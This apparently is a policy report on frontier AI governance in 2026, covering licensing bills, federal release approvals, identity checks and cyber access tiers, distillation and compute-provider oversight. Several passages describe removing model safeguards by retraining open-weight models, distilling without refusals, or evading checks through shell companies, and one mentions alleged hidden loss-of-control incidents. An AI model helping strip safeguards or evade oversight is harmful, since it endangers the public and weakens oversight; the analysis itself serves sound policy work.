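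They did not want to license the systems of 2023 and would have reserved licenses for the riskiest activities, where other rules seemed inadequate. Licensing was nevertheless fairly popular at the time. *Certified Safe* (2024), which sets out a detailed licensing scheme, notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman and RAND's Jason Matheny both supported licensing in testimony to the Senate. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how political opinion later turned against such rules, while states and other governments began to agree on published safety frameworks.

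Critics of licensing worry about barriers to entry, because an established company can spread the cost of lawyers and evaluations over billions in revenue that a newcomer doesn't have. The high thresholds weaken this objection, since a company that can pay $170 million for one training run can probably afford to document it. Delay may be a bigger burden than paperwork, because a 30-day review takes up half the time between releases if a company releases a model every two months.

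Licensing could also lead to capture, in which the regulator ends up serving the companies it regulates. In 2023 the usual suspicion was that leading developers wanted licenses to keep competitors out. Evidence from 2026 points more towards companies seeking lenient rules. According to Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress that was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably would have made blocking a dangerous model even harder than it already was. OpenAI, which had supported licensing, said in June 2026 that government review of access should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

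Regulators may also lack the expertise to judge a model. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that a requirement proposed by OpenAI would have little force if CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, lacked the staff and tools to evaluate every frontier release. The FRONTIER Act had a similar problem in July. It gave a new Commerce Department official a long list of regulations to write but created the post in one line of the definitions, as *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out. Lack of expertise is a serious objection, but more money could largely solve it, since the institute counts only about five frontier developers.

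### Federal approval without a licensing law

In 2026 the US government began approving some releases without a licensing law. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2 asks developers to voluntarily submit their most capable models up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The order explicitly does not require licenses. Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have required them without a supporting statute, and the order cites none.

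Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. But the whole public lost access, presumably because Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign. The models returned on July 1, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). This use of export controls seems hard to reconcile with the department's old position that letting a foreigner use a program on a US server was not an export.

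On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose participation it had told the government about. Altman said the government had requested the limited launch, which he called "bad news." On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

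Conner, who wrote both that article and the October analysis in Lawfare, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. That seems fair, because OpenAI accepted a condition and waited for clearance two weeks after seeing what could happen to a company whose models worried the government.

However, developers cannot read the rules, because the administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. Tech Policy Press's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* notes that even the definition of a covered model is unclear. It suggests keeping the detailed tests classified but publishing a simple compute or capability screen, so that developers at least know whether they face a review.

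Secrecy also makes abuse easier. Conner acknowledges that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but the Defense Department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic. An administration could delay a critic's model and approve a supporter's without explaining either decision. The June withdrawal made this risk seem less remote, and it is now probably the best reason to put licensing criteria and a right of appeal into law.

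### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious frontier AI bills before it, and none had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act in November. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act in December, and three House members published the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft.

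| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Not required | Required | Models must meet government safety standards |
| Evaluators | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Power to block a model | Emergency orders | Refusing approval | Blocking a release, plus emergency orders |

MONITOR is closest to the licensing that Anderljung and colleagues described, and would give the current federal practice a basis in law. FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards. Its July version would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the developer could demand a hearing and go to court. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million per violation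 per day.

The July text also made these orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on such grounds. If it had been law in June, the government would have had to justify in writing any withdrawal of Mythos and Fable on those grounds, and Anthropic could have challenged the decision.

The choice of evaluator affects both expertise and independence. The July FRONTIER Act would have each of the largest developers hire its own IVO, which might hesitate to upset a major client. To address this, the bill would require the government to license the evaluators and report yearly on their independence from the industry. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that the government could do the evaluations faster and more independently itself, since there are so few frontier developers. SAFE takes this approach, but the government would have to compete with AI companies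 for staff.

SAFE would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, or limit the inputs to its research, which could presumably include compute. Most of SAFE's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. Meanwhile, the executive branch continues to act without a statute. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

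### What a developer knows that a cloud provider does not

The cloud provider in the example can see that its customer used about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. It does not know whether the model gave useful advice on making a virus, whether the developer fixed this by retraining the model or only by filtering its answers, or how easily a tester got past the filter. The developer knows all of this, and may learn of a problem months before releasing the model to the public.

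A developer also knows what it plans to do next. It can use a model internally to write code and run experiments without ever releasing it. To a cloud provider, this internal use looks much like any other use of a finished model. Under the July FRONTIER Act, large developers would report catastrophic risks from internal use, and SAFE would test models before internal deployment as well as before release.

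Some of the newest proposals depend on this inside knowledge. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that a report commissioned by California's governor in November 2026 recommends letting the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains a more powerful successor. They also mention limiting the share of compute that a company spends on research. A cloud provider could measure the company's total compute but would struggle to tell how much of it went to research.

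The developer can also fix the problem by retraining the model, strengthening its safeguards, or releasing it to fewer people. A cloud provider can only cut off service, which would stop the developer's safety tests along with everything else. A duty on developers also covers the models that a company such as Google trains in its own data centers, where no outside cloud provider can check them.

### Developers that stay silent

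A regulator that relies on registration has to know that a developer exists. A little-known company that trains a model for its own use is harder to find than OpenAI or Google, which advertise their models publicly, especially if the company works abroad. It might never offer its model in the EU or work in New York, so neither the EU's law nor New York's would apply. Even the July FRONTIER Act required registration only from developers that had spent at least $1 billion. At $2.50 an hour for each H100, a company could pay for five runs of 10²⁶ operations and stay below that threshold.

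A regulator also learns mostly what known developers choose to disclose. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups told Senate leaders that AI companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents involving unreleased models. Their letter does not name a concealed incident, so it is weak evidence of how much companies hide. But a regulator without its own access could not easily disprove their claim. Research on taxes also gives general reasons to doubt unchecked self-reports.

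Audits, whistleblowers and resident evaluators make it harder for a known developer to misreport a test or leave out an incident, but they do little to find developers that regulators don't know about. An evaluator working inside OpenAI, for example, would learn nothing about a company that never registered.

### The missing role for compute providers

Cloud companies could help find such developers, but the main laws (the AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act) don't require compute providers to identify or report customers who train large models. SB 53 plans a public cloud called CalCompute, but to widen access to computing rather than to check developers. Trahan's summary of the July FRONTIER Act lists no duty for cloud companies either, and Hashim and colleagues mention none in MONITOR or SAFE. Google and Microsoft may have duties under these laws as developers, but not for renting out chips.

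Earlier proposals also put duties on cloud companies. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down their work. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a US Senate bill, would have put frontier models, advanced chips and infrastructure as a service under one review office. Neither became law, and their successors kept the duties on developers but dropped those on cloud companies.

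Cloud providers could easily add a basic check that developers have met their reporting duties. The July FRONTIER Act calls for a public registry of developers, so a provider could look up a customer before renting it thousands of chips. Heim and colleagues propose withholding compute until a developer proves that it has notified the government, and the registry would let a provider confirm this in a few minutes. But because of the bill's $1 billion spending test, many customers would legally be missing from the registry. The check would work much better if every developer planning a run above the compute threshold had to register before starting it.

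## Identity checks on the users of AI models

Most people who might misuse an advanced AI model will use an account to send requests to a model on someone else's servers, without ever training a model or renting a chip. Whoever runs the model can check users' identities, examine their requests, refuse a request or close an account. These checks continue for as long as people use the model, unlike government approval before its release. AI companies have mostly designed the checks themselves, and in 2026 they made them considerably stricter for the most sensitive uses.

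### From account to verification

Suppose a small firm in Lyon tests other companies' security by breaking into their networks with permission. It wants Anthropic's model, Claude, to help write exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws.

The firm first opens a paid account with an email address and a payment card. These show that someone can pay but give little evidence of who that person is.

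Anthropic also bars the use of Claude in China and some other places, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies controlled by owners there, wherever those companies operate. The ban covers any company more than 50% owned by companies headquartered in those places, according to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). The firm in Lyon would pass, and a Singapore company with a 30% Chinese shareholder probably would too, unless that shareholder controlled it in some other way. The 2024 US proposal for cloud providers would at least have required someone to identify the shareholder.

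Anthropic may then verify the firm by asking for its legal name, address and registration number, and by asking the applicant for a physical photo ID and sometimes a selfie. A contractor, Persona, holds the images, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. OpenAI's process is similar and can include checks against business registers and tax records, according to its *API Organization Verification*. OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organization.

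Anthropic uses identity checks for only a few purposes, and OpenAI requires them only for certain products and models. An ordinary customer can still use very capable models without one.

### Restricted tiers for cybersecurity

Claude would refuse much of the firm's work. An exploit that helps a security team test a repair can also help a criminal break in, so Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, according to the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Customers can apply for one of three tiers with looser safeguards. OpenAI has a similar program, Daybreak, with two tiers.

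| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Analyzing malware, responding to attacks | Individuals and organizations | No default limit on the number of users |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorized break-ins, writing exploits | Organizations | 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 users; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |
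| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Reviewing code, analyzing malware | Individuals and organizations | The newest models keep their standard safeguards |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced authorized testing, research on software flaws | Organizations | The GPT-6 Cyber model needs separate approval |

The firm in Lyon would apply for Red Team Access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists what a small testing firm without formal accreditation must provide: a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent report or client reference. Anthropic aims to answer in two weeks but is running late because of high demand. The firm would need separate approval to work for clients. Its own staff would have to operate Claude, and clients could receive only finished work that the staff had reviewed.

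These checks establish much more than a customer's name. They take time, which may be why Anthropic limits the closest scrutiny to a small group of customers. Organizations applying for Defense Access mainly have to verify their identity, describe their work and attest to basic security measures, and Anthropic aims to decide in two days.

A verified account is valuable to a thief because it gives access to abilities the thief could not get under their own name. Individuals in OpenAI's program therefore need a physical security key to log in, and OpenAI withdraws approval from anyone who no longer has a suitable one. They also go through a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI still had to remove some individuals' access to Daybreak Blue after finding a fault in its verification process, and asked them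 to reapply.

Approval in one field doesn't extend to others. The firm's cybersecurity access wouldn't lift Claude's safeguards on biology. Anthropic also forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

### What the requests reveal

A compute provider can see that a customer's chips are busy and perhaps whether they are training or running a model. The company running the model can also see that one user wants a translation while another wants a working exploit for a hospital's software. It can answer the first request and refuse the second, even if both run on the same chip.

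A request alone may not reveal its purpose, though. A tester with a signed contract can reasonably ask a model to "find a way into this network", but the same request is criminal from someone without a contract. In an example from BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, a security firm looking for flaws at a bank should get help that an unknown entity in North Korea should not. Checking both the user's identity and the content of the request is therefore much more useful than checking either alone. Anthropic asks some applicants to confirm that someone with authority over the systems being tested approves each test in advance, but it cannot easily check every approval.

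To monitor use, Anthropic's software flags suspicious requests, and the cyber program normally requires that people be able to review the flags. Customers in the program therefore usually have to let Anthropic retain their data, although some organizations are exempt. Many companies dislike this because records of a security test show where their systems are weak. Anthropic is preparing a system that will let eligible organizations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

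Verifying all users would increase the risk to privacy. BlueDot points out that people treat AI models as therapists or close friends, and a company that linked those conversations to a passport could do a lot of harm by leaking them. Companies have little reason to identify someone who only wants comfort or a recipe. Requiring strict checks only for dangerous abilities avoids most of this problem, but it leaves the company with less information about users who spread a harmful project over many innocent-looking requests.

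If the company finds misuse, it can limit a customer's access or close the account, and it can restore access if it made a mistake. Suspension works quickly, but it can't take back an exploit that the customer has already copied.

### Models sold through cloud companies

The firm in Lyon may not want to buy Claude from Anthropic. If it has an account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, it can use Claude there and pay through its existing contract. Amazon already knows the firm as a cloud customer, but Anthropic still wants to verify it before loosening the safeguards.

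To connect the two checks, the firm links its cloud account to an Anthropic account and runs a command that proves it controls the cloud account. It then goes through Anthropic's usual application. OpenAI also requires its own approval for customers who use Daybreak through Amazon, and says that a purchase or contract doesn't guarantee access. US government security teams go through the same two checks when they use Claude Mythos 5.2 in GovCloud, Amazon's cloud region for government work, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

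The identity checks done by cloud providers and AI developers partly overlap, since both may collect the same legal name and address. But the cloud provider mainly needs to know who will pay and whether it may lawfully serve them. The developer needs to know whether a customer has a good reason to ask for exploits, which the cloud provider has no particular expertise in judging.

Even after verifying a customer, a developer may have trouble finding out what the customer does, because it may also depend on the cloud company to see the requests. On Google's platform, customers in Anthropic's cyber program have to turn on data sharing with Anthropic. Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support human review of safety flags, so only organizations with an exemption from data retention can use the cyber tiers there.

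The end user becomes harder to identify when another company builds an app on the model:

| How someone uses the model | Who holds that person's account | Who can examine the requests |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from the developer | Developer | Developer |
| Through a cloud platform | Cloud company | Cloud company, and sometimes the developer |
| Through another company's app | App company | App company, and whoever runs the model |
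| Open-weight model on rented chips | Cloud company, if the person rents the chips | Normally only the person running the model |
| Open-weight model on the person's own chips | Nobody | Only the person running the model |

Both developers limit resale in their restricted tiers to keep track of end users. OpenAI forbids customers to pass Daybreak on to anyone else. Anthropic allows some services and defensive products, but does not yet allow products that let outside customers write their own requests to the model. These rules limit the number of intermediaries between the developer and the end user, but they also exclude some useful products.

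### Open-weight models

All these checks depend on the model staying on servers that the developer or its partners control. Once someone downloads an open-weight model, the developer can't see the requests or suspend the user. The user can also retrain the model not to refuse requests. The same would be true of a stolen copy of a closed model.

How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which rivaled Claude Fable 5 on key benchmarks, according to DW. DW presented it as the latest sign that China's developers, who have concentrated on open models, were catching up. Fable 5 was already public when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw it on June 12, so by this comparison the lag was at least five weeks, and more likely months than years. This measure is rough because benchmarks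 can miss weaknesses that appear in real work, and Anthropic has since released stronger models.

Restricting a dangerous ability in a closed model therefore gives defenders time to prepare before others can get it without any check. Anthropic gave organizations that secure critical software early access to Mythos so they could look for flaws before attackers had similar tools. But a few months may not be enough for a hospital or water company that updates its software once a year.

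Chinese businesses and government services widely use open models such as DeepSeek's and Alibaba's Qwen, according to DW. Anysphere, the US company that makes the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged basing a product on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*.

In July 2026, the US government was reportedly considering a ban or other curbs on foreign-made open models, according to Prothom Alo's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*. A ban could protect US companies from a flawed or hostile model, but it would do almost nothing to prevent misuse, because a criminal who wants an unmonitored model would ignore the ban.

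### Distillation

A developer can also use access to a closed model to train its own model. In distillation, the developer sends a strong model many questions, records the answers, and trains another model to give similar answers. The second model is often smaller and cheaper to run, so companies commonly distill their own models. Distillation is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models.

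In February 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reported that others had distilled their models without permission. According to Lawfare, Anthropic said that Chinese developers had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries to Gemini. Anthropic's figures come to an average of about 670 exchanges per account, no more than a busy programmer might make in a few weeks, so checking each account separately would often reveal nothing unusual.

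The computing needed to learn from so many answers is small. Suppose each exchange produced 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and the developer trained a model that uses 30 billion parameters for each token. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so one pass through the data would need

16 million exchanges × 2,000 tokens × 30 billion parameters × 6 ≈ 6 × 10²¹ operations.

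At 40% utilization, 760 H100s could do this distillation in about five hours. A data center can rent that many chips to a Chinese company before the November 2026 rule requires a license. The computing required is less than a thousandth of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The developer would still need a capable model to start from, which takes far more computing to train, but a check on compute would be very unlikely to detect the distillation itself.

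In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distillation on an "industrial scale". Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and says that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. According to the agencies, the companies collected billions of tokens and spread their requests over developers' own services, cloud platforms and other intermediaries. The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

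Some of the details are doubtful. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1. The list of models that Moonshot used also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone can run, so OpenAI had no account to check.

Other evidence supports the general claim that distillation is widespread in China. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip* (2026) is based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. An earlier Reuters review found that Chinese military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train specialized systems that can run locally, according to The Citizen's *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence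 systems*. It's less clear how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with US ones. Reuters reported that one US official said Washington sees it as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations in July, after US officials had threatened investigations and sanctions over Kimi K3. The ministry said the claims "lack factual basis and legal grounds" and apply double standards, according to Prothom Alo. In talks that month, Chinese officials also reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

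The Chinese position is reasonable on distillation itself, which the US agencies also call legitimate and useful. It is weaker on how the companies allegedly got access, because opening accounts under false pretenses is different from training on outputs one is allowed to use. The charge of double standards depends on which US practice the ministry means. Anysphere built on a Chinese model, but Moonshot had published that model for others to use.

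The agencies recommend that US developers look for unusual accounts and patterns of use, subtly change the answers their models give to suspected distillers, and share information with each other, cloud platforms and resellers. Sharing information is probably the most important, because a campaign spread over several companies may look small to each of them. Changing the answers is riskier, because a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing why, and might rely on them.

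Stricter identity checks would also help by making each false account harder to set up. If a developer verified the business behind every heavily used account, a distiller would need either thousands of convincing fake companies or far fewer accounts that each sent many more requests, which would make them easier to spot. But the checks would burden many honest customers, and a verified customer could still pass the model's answers on to others.

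Distillation can also strip away a model's safety guardrails, a White House memo warned in April 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The developer of the new model chooses which of the original model's answers to train it on, and doesn't have to include the refusals. If the developer then publishes the new model's weights, people can use abilities that originally required an identity check without going through one.

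### Whether checks on users are enough

If the developer can read every request, governments would largely be right to concentrate on checking users and leave cloud providers alone when the concern is misuse of hosted models. Someone who wants Claude to write ransomware uses a tiny part of a server that thousands of other people share, so a check on Anthropic's cloud provider would reveal only that Anthropic was running its own model. Anthropic can refuse that one request. Requiring the cloud provider to inspect it as well would cost money and reduce privacy for very little extra safety.

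Identity checks by OpenAI and Anthropic, however careful, would miss a company that rents 10,000 H100s to train its own model, because it doesn't need an account with either of them. They would have no reason to know about the training run, but the company's cloud provider would know about it from the order. Only the company itself could later check the new model's users, and it may be the company a regulator is worried about. It could also decide not to check them, keep the model for itself, or publish it.

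Cloud checks are much less useful against someone who misuses an existing open-weight model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model would fit on 16 of them, or two ordinary servers. Renting them would cost about $40 an hour at $2.50 per chip. A provider could ask the renter for identification, but 16 chips are far below any of the proposed thresholds, and the order would look like thousands of others. Once the model is public, neither a cloud check nor an identity check on model users is likely to stop this person. A cloud check would have been most likely to work while someone was still training the model.

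## The four checkpoints tested on the same cases

A chip seller, a compute provider, an AI developer and the operator of a model interface (an API or app for using a finished model) know different things and can stop different people. The table compares what they can detect, who they can exclude, when they can act, who they reach and how many of each there are.

| | Chip seller | Compute provider | AI developer | Interface operator |
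|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects | Who bought the chips and, with tracking, whether they moved | Who rents chips, how many and for how long | What the model can do, and what comes next | Who sends requests, and what they ask for |
| Can exclude | A buyer, along with all the buyer's customers | One customer | Nobody else from training | One user, or one request |
| Can act | Months or years before training | From the order to the end of the run | At any stage | Once the model exists |
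| Reaches | Buyers of new chips | Customers who rent | Developers that regulators know about | Users of hosted models |
| Number of regulated parties | Five for most chips | From a few dozen to over 17,000 | About five at the frontier, possibly a dozen with Chinese rivals | Few operators, but a vast number of customers |

What each company can detect depends on what its business requires it to know. Nvidia needs to know who is paying for its chips but not what they will compute. A cloud provider has to measure use to bill its customers. Only the developer routinely tests a new model, and users' requests go only to the company running it.

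Exclusion becomes more precise further along the chain, but it also comes later. If Nvidia refuses to supply a data center in Johor, it also shuts out the center's honest customers, but it does so before any training. An interface operator can refuse a single request, but only after the model is finished. A developer can decide not to train or release its own model, but it can't stop a rival from doing so.

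Chip sales have the widest reach because nearly every developer depends on new chips, directly or through a cloud. But refusing to sell chips doesn't affect those already in use, and a US rule would have little effect on Huawei's sales within China. Oversight through cloud providers misses companies that own their chips, oversight of developers misses those that nobody has heard of, and controls on model access miss models that people run themselves.

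### How many companies would have to comply

Heim and colleagues expect cloud regulation to affect few companies. They want it to cover only providers with large-scale AI infrastructure, and customers whose projects cost tens of millions of dollars or more. Whether the number stays small depends on the compute threshold and on who counts as a provider.

The US proposal of January 2024 set no threshold for its identity checks, and the Commerce Department estimated that it would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. Four large providers dominate the market, according to the Federal Register (2024). The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group that opposed the proposal, argued that the proposal's definition of infrastructure better matched a Census category with over 17,000 entities.

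Counts of GPU rental companies are more useful for AI. Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025) rated 84 of these companies and tracked 209 in *ClusterMAX™ 2.0*, and put their coverage at 95% by volume. An earlier list from their firm, SemiAnalysis, had 131 companies, according to Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis*.

| Who counts as a provider | Number |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies that dominate the US market | 4 |
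| Main US providers, the department's low estimate | 25 |
| GPU clouds that SemiAnalysis rated in November 2025 | 84 |
| GPU clouds that SemiAnalysis tracked | 209 |
| Main US providers and all telecommunications resellers | 1,837 |
| US entities in the Census category that includes web hosting | Over 17,000 |

The coalition had a reason to want a high number, and most web hosts could not train a large model. The department's paperwork estimate of about 900 companies isn't much better evidence. Its figure for yearly updates, 929, is almost exactly halfway between 25 and 1,837, so it is probably an average of the two rather than a count.

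A rule about frontier training would cover far fewer companies. About 32,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed would perform 10²⁶ operations. Hyperscalers could supply that many, and so could some neoclouds, whose largest contracts cover roughly 100,000 GPUs, according to measuredai's *Neoclouds*. Providers keep their own figures secret, so my guess is very unreliable, but a few dozen companies seems a reasonable upper estimate.

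Such a rule would still have to deal with resellers. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition points out that the chip owner may have no reason to hold the end customer's name or payment details, and resellers guard their customer lists. A shell company could hide behind a reseller if the rule covered only owners. Extending the rule to resellers would add an unknown number of companies. The Commerce Department couldn't estimate how many foreign resellers there are, because only the US providers have that information.

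National operators add to the uncertainty. SemiAnalysis has a category for "sovereign" GPU clouds. Many governments also run scientific supercomputers, though Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that most were not designed for training AI models.

The regulated companies at the other checkpoints are easier to count. Epoch AI attributes the vast majority of AI compute to chips from five designers. Smaller designers usually need an outside manufacturer, which gives regulators another place to check. When a designer without US approval orders an advanced logic chip, the manufacturer must presume the chip is a controlled data-center chip. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule left fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

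Only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and they do so once or twice a year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The Institute for Security and Technology counts about five developers, which would imply five to ten runs a year. Adding the six Chinese companies that US agencies accused of distillation gives about eleven developers, though not all six are necessarily at the frontier. Both counts include only known developers, so they don't show how many others a regulator has missed.

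Few companies host the leading models, but they have to check a very large number of customers. Anthropic found 24,000 fraudulent accounts linked to Chinese distillation alone, which is more than the coalition's highest count of cloud providers. *Beyond Training* (2026) contrasts the few large customers who commit to long training jobs with the many small requests, often written by software, that reach an API.

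Cloud regulation therefore covers few parties if it applies only to frontier training. A threshold of 760 H100s, as in the November rule, could affect most of the GPU clouds that SemiAnalysis tracks. With no threshold, the regulation would cover thousands of parties.

### Four cases

The table shows who could notice a problem in four cases, and when.

| | Chip seller | Compute provider | AI developer | Interface operator |
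|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shell company rents 1,000 chips abroad for a restricted parent | Before delivery, if the plan is already known | At the order, if it traces the parent | The parent knows but stays silent | Nobody |
| A large developer trains in its own data center | At the purchase, unless the developer designs its own chips | Only the developer itself | Before training | After release |
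| An unknown startup rents enough chips for a frontier run | Nobody | At the order | The startup, if it reports | After release, if it releases the model |
| A small group adapts an open-weight model on 16 chips | Nobody | Probably nobody | The original developer, before publication | Nobody |

### A shell company with a restricted parent

Suppose a Singapore company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Shenzhen rents 1,000 H100s in Osaka for 90 days. The rent would be about $5.7 million at $2.65 per chip per hour, the May 2026 price that measuredai reports for one-year contracts.

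The exporter may have delivered the chips long before this customer appeared, and a location check would find every chip in place.

The operator has the best chance to notice, because the Singapore company must sign a contract with it. The chips' combined TPP is about 15.8 million, above the limit of 12 million, so the operator needs a license if it knows about the parent in Shenzhen. It can refuse the order before the customer uses any chips. If it discovers the parent after 30 days, it can still end the contract, but the customer will already have performed about 10²⁴ operations.

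A threshold based on training compute would not help here, because even after 90 days the total would be only 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the EU's threshold. Only the order's owner would look unusual.

The parent could also rent 500 chips from each of two unrelated operators. Each order would have a TPP of about 7.9 million, and the November rule adds up capacity only across linked data centers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes audits of how much compute each customer receives, and says the audits would probably need a platform for providers to share information.

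Reporting laws for developers would not help, because the parent company is the developer and has a strong incentive not to report itself. Checks on model users would not catch it either, unless it also wanted to distill a model such as Claude.

### A developer with its own data center

Suppose Meta runs 100,000 H100s in its own data center for 90 days and performs about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. There is no rental order to examine.

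If Meta bought the chips from Nvidia, Nvidia would have known about the purchase long before the run. If Google used chips of its own design, no outside seller would be involved, though the manufacturer would know how many it made. Neither Nvidia nor the manufacturer would know when a particular training run began.

A government could still use the supply of chips as leverage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests making access to the latest chips conditional on participation in a regulatory scheme. This could influence even a company that never rents compute, but it works slowly, because Meta could finish the run on the chips it had before it needed the next generation.

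A provider check would require Meta to keep records on itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that data centers already meter their power use, so an electricity company could confirm that Meta was using a lot of power. But the company couldn't tell whether Meta was training a new model or running an existing one, and it shouldn't decide which of those uses deserves electricity.

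Reporting laws are strongest in this case. Regulators know Meta exists, it has a lot to lose from a fine, and it would have to notify the European Commission if it planned to offer the model in the EU. An interface check would begin only after release, and Meta would check its own users.

A company that wants to hide its data center is much harder to deal with. One expert interviewed by Lehdonvirta and colleagues thought that smuggled chips in China probably went into private clusters, because a public cloud that openly broke export rules could lose its business with Nvidia. A company hiding its own data center would have no outside provider to report it and would not report itself. The best remaining clues would be chips that go missing abroad and satellite images of the data center's cooling equipment.

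### An unknown startup with a frontier-sized order

An unknown startup wants to rent 32,000 H100s for 90 days, enough for 10²⁶ operations. At $2.65 per GPU-hour, this would cost about $183 million. If the provider required a full-year rental, the cost would rise to about $740 million.

No provider would commit so many scarce chips to an unknown customer without asking where the money came from. According to measuredai, large neocloud deals are individually negotiated, last several years and often reserve a whole site for one customer. The provider would therefore know about the startup well before training began. It could refuse the order, ask for proof that the startup had notified a regulator, or shut down the run partway through.

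The other three checkpoints are not as well placed as the cloud provider. Nvidia sold the chips to the provider and may never have heard of the startup. The startup might report its plans, but the $1 billion spending test in the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have exempted it from registering. There would be no interface to check until the model was finished.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objects that providers cannot monitor workloads and would have to take customers' word on whether they were training AI. This fairly describes a web host with thousands of small customers. But a provider that has negotiated a contract for 32,000 connected AI chips doesn't need to inspect the workload to suspect a large training run.

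The timing of the report matters more. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that providers report each customer's total compute twice a year. If the reporting period ended on June 30, a startup that began its run on January 2 could finish almost three months before the provider had to report it. Requiring providers to report large orders when the customer signs would avoid this problem.

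The provider also needs a legal reason to act. Apparently no US rule in force in early December 2026 required it to report an ordinary startup that placed such an order, or to refuse the order. A thorough identity check might confirm only that the startup had real founders and rich investors, without showing whether its model was dangerous.

### A small group with an open-weight model

Finally, suppose four people rent 16 H100s for two weeks to remove the safeguards from an open-weight model and make it better at breaking into computers. The rent is about $14,000. They use at most 8 × 10²¹ operations, less than a thousandth of the EU's threshold, and their chips have about 2% of the TPP in the November rule.

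Neither a chip seller nor a cloud provider would find two servers unusual, and the group could also use a university's machines or buy old ones. Under the 2024 proposal, a US provider would have verified a foreign customer's identity. That might have given the police a name to start with after an attack, but it would have been much less likely to prevent one. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition quotes a presidential advisory committee that considered the same kind of identity check unlikely to reduce foreign hackers' abuse of US infrastructure.

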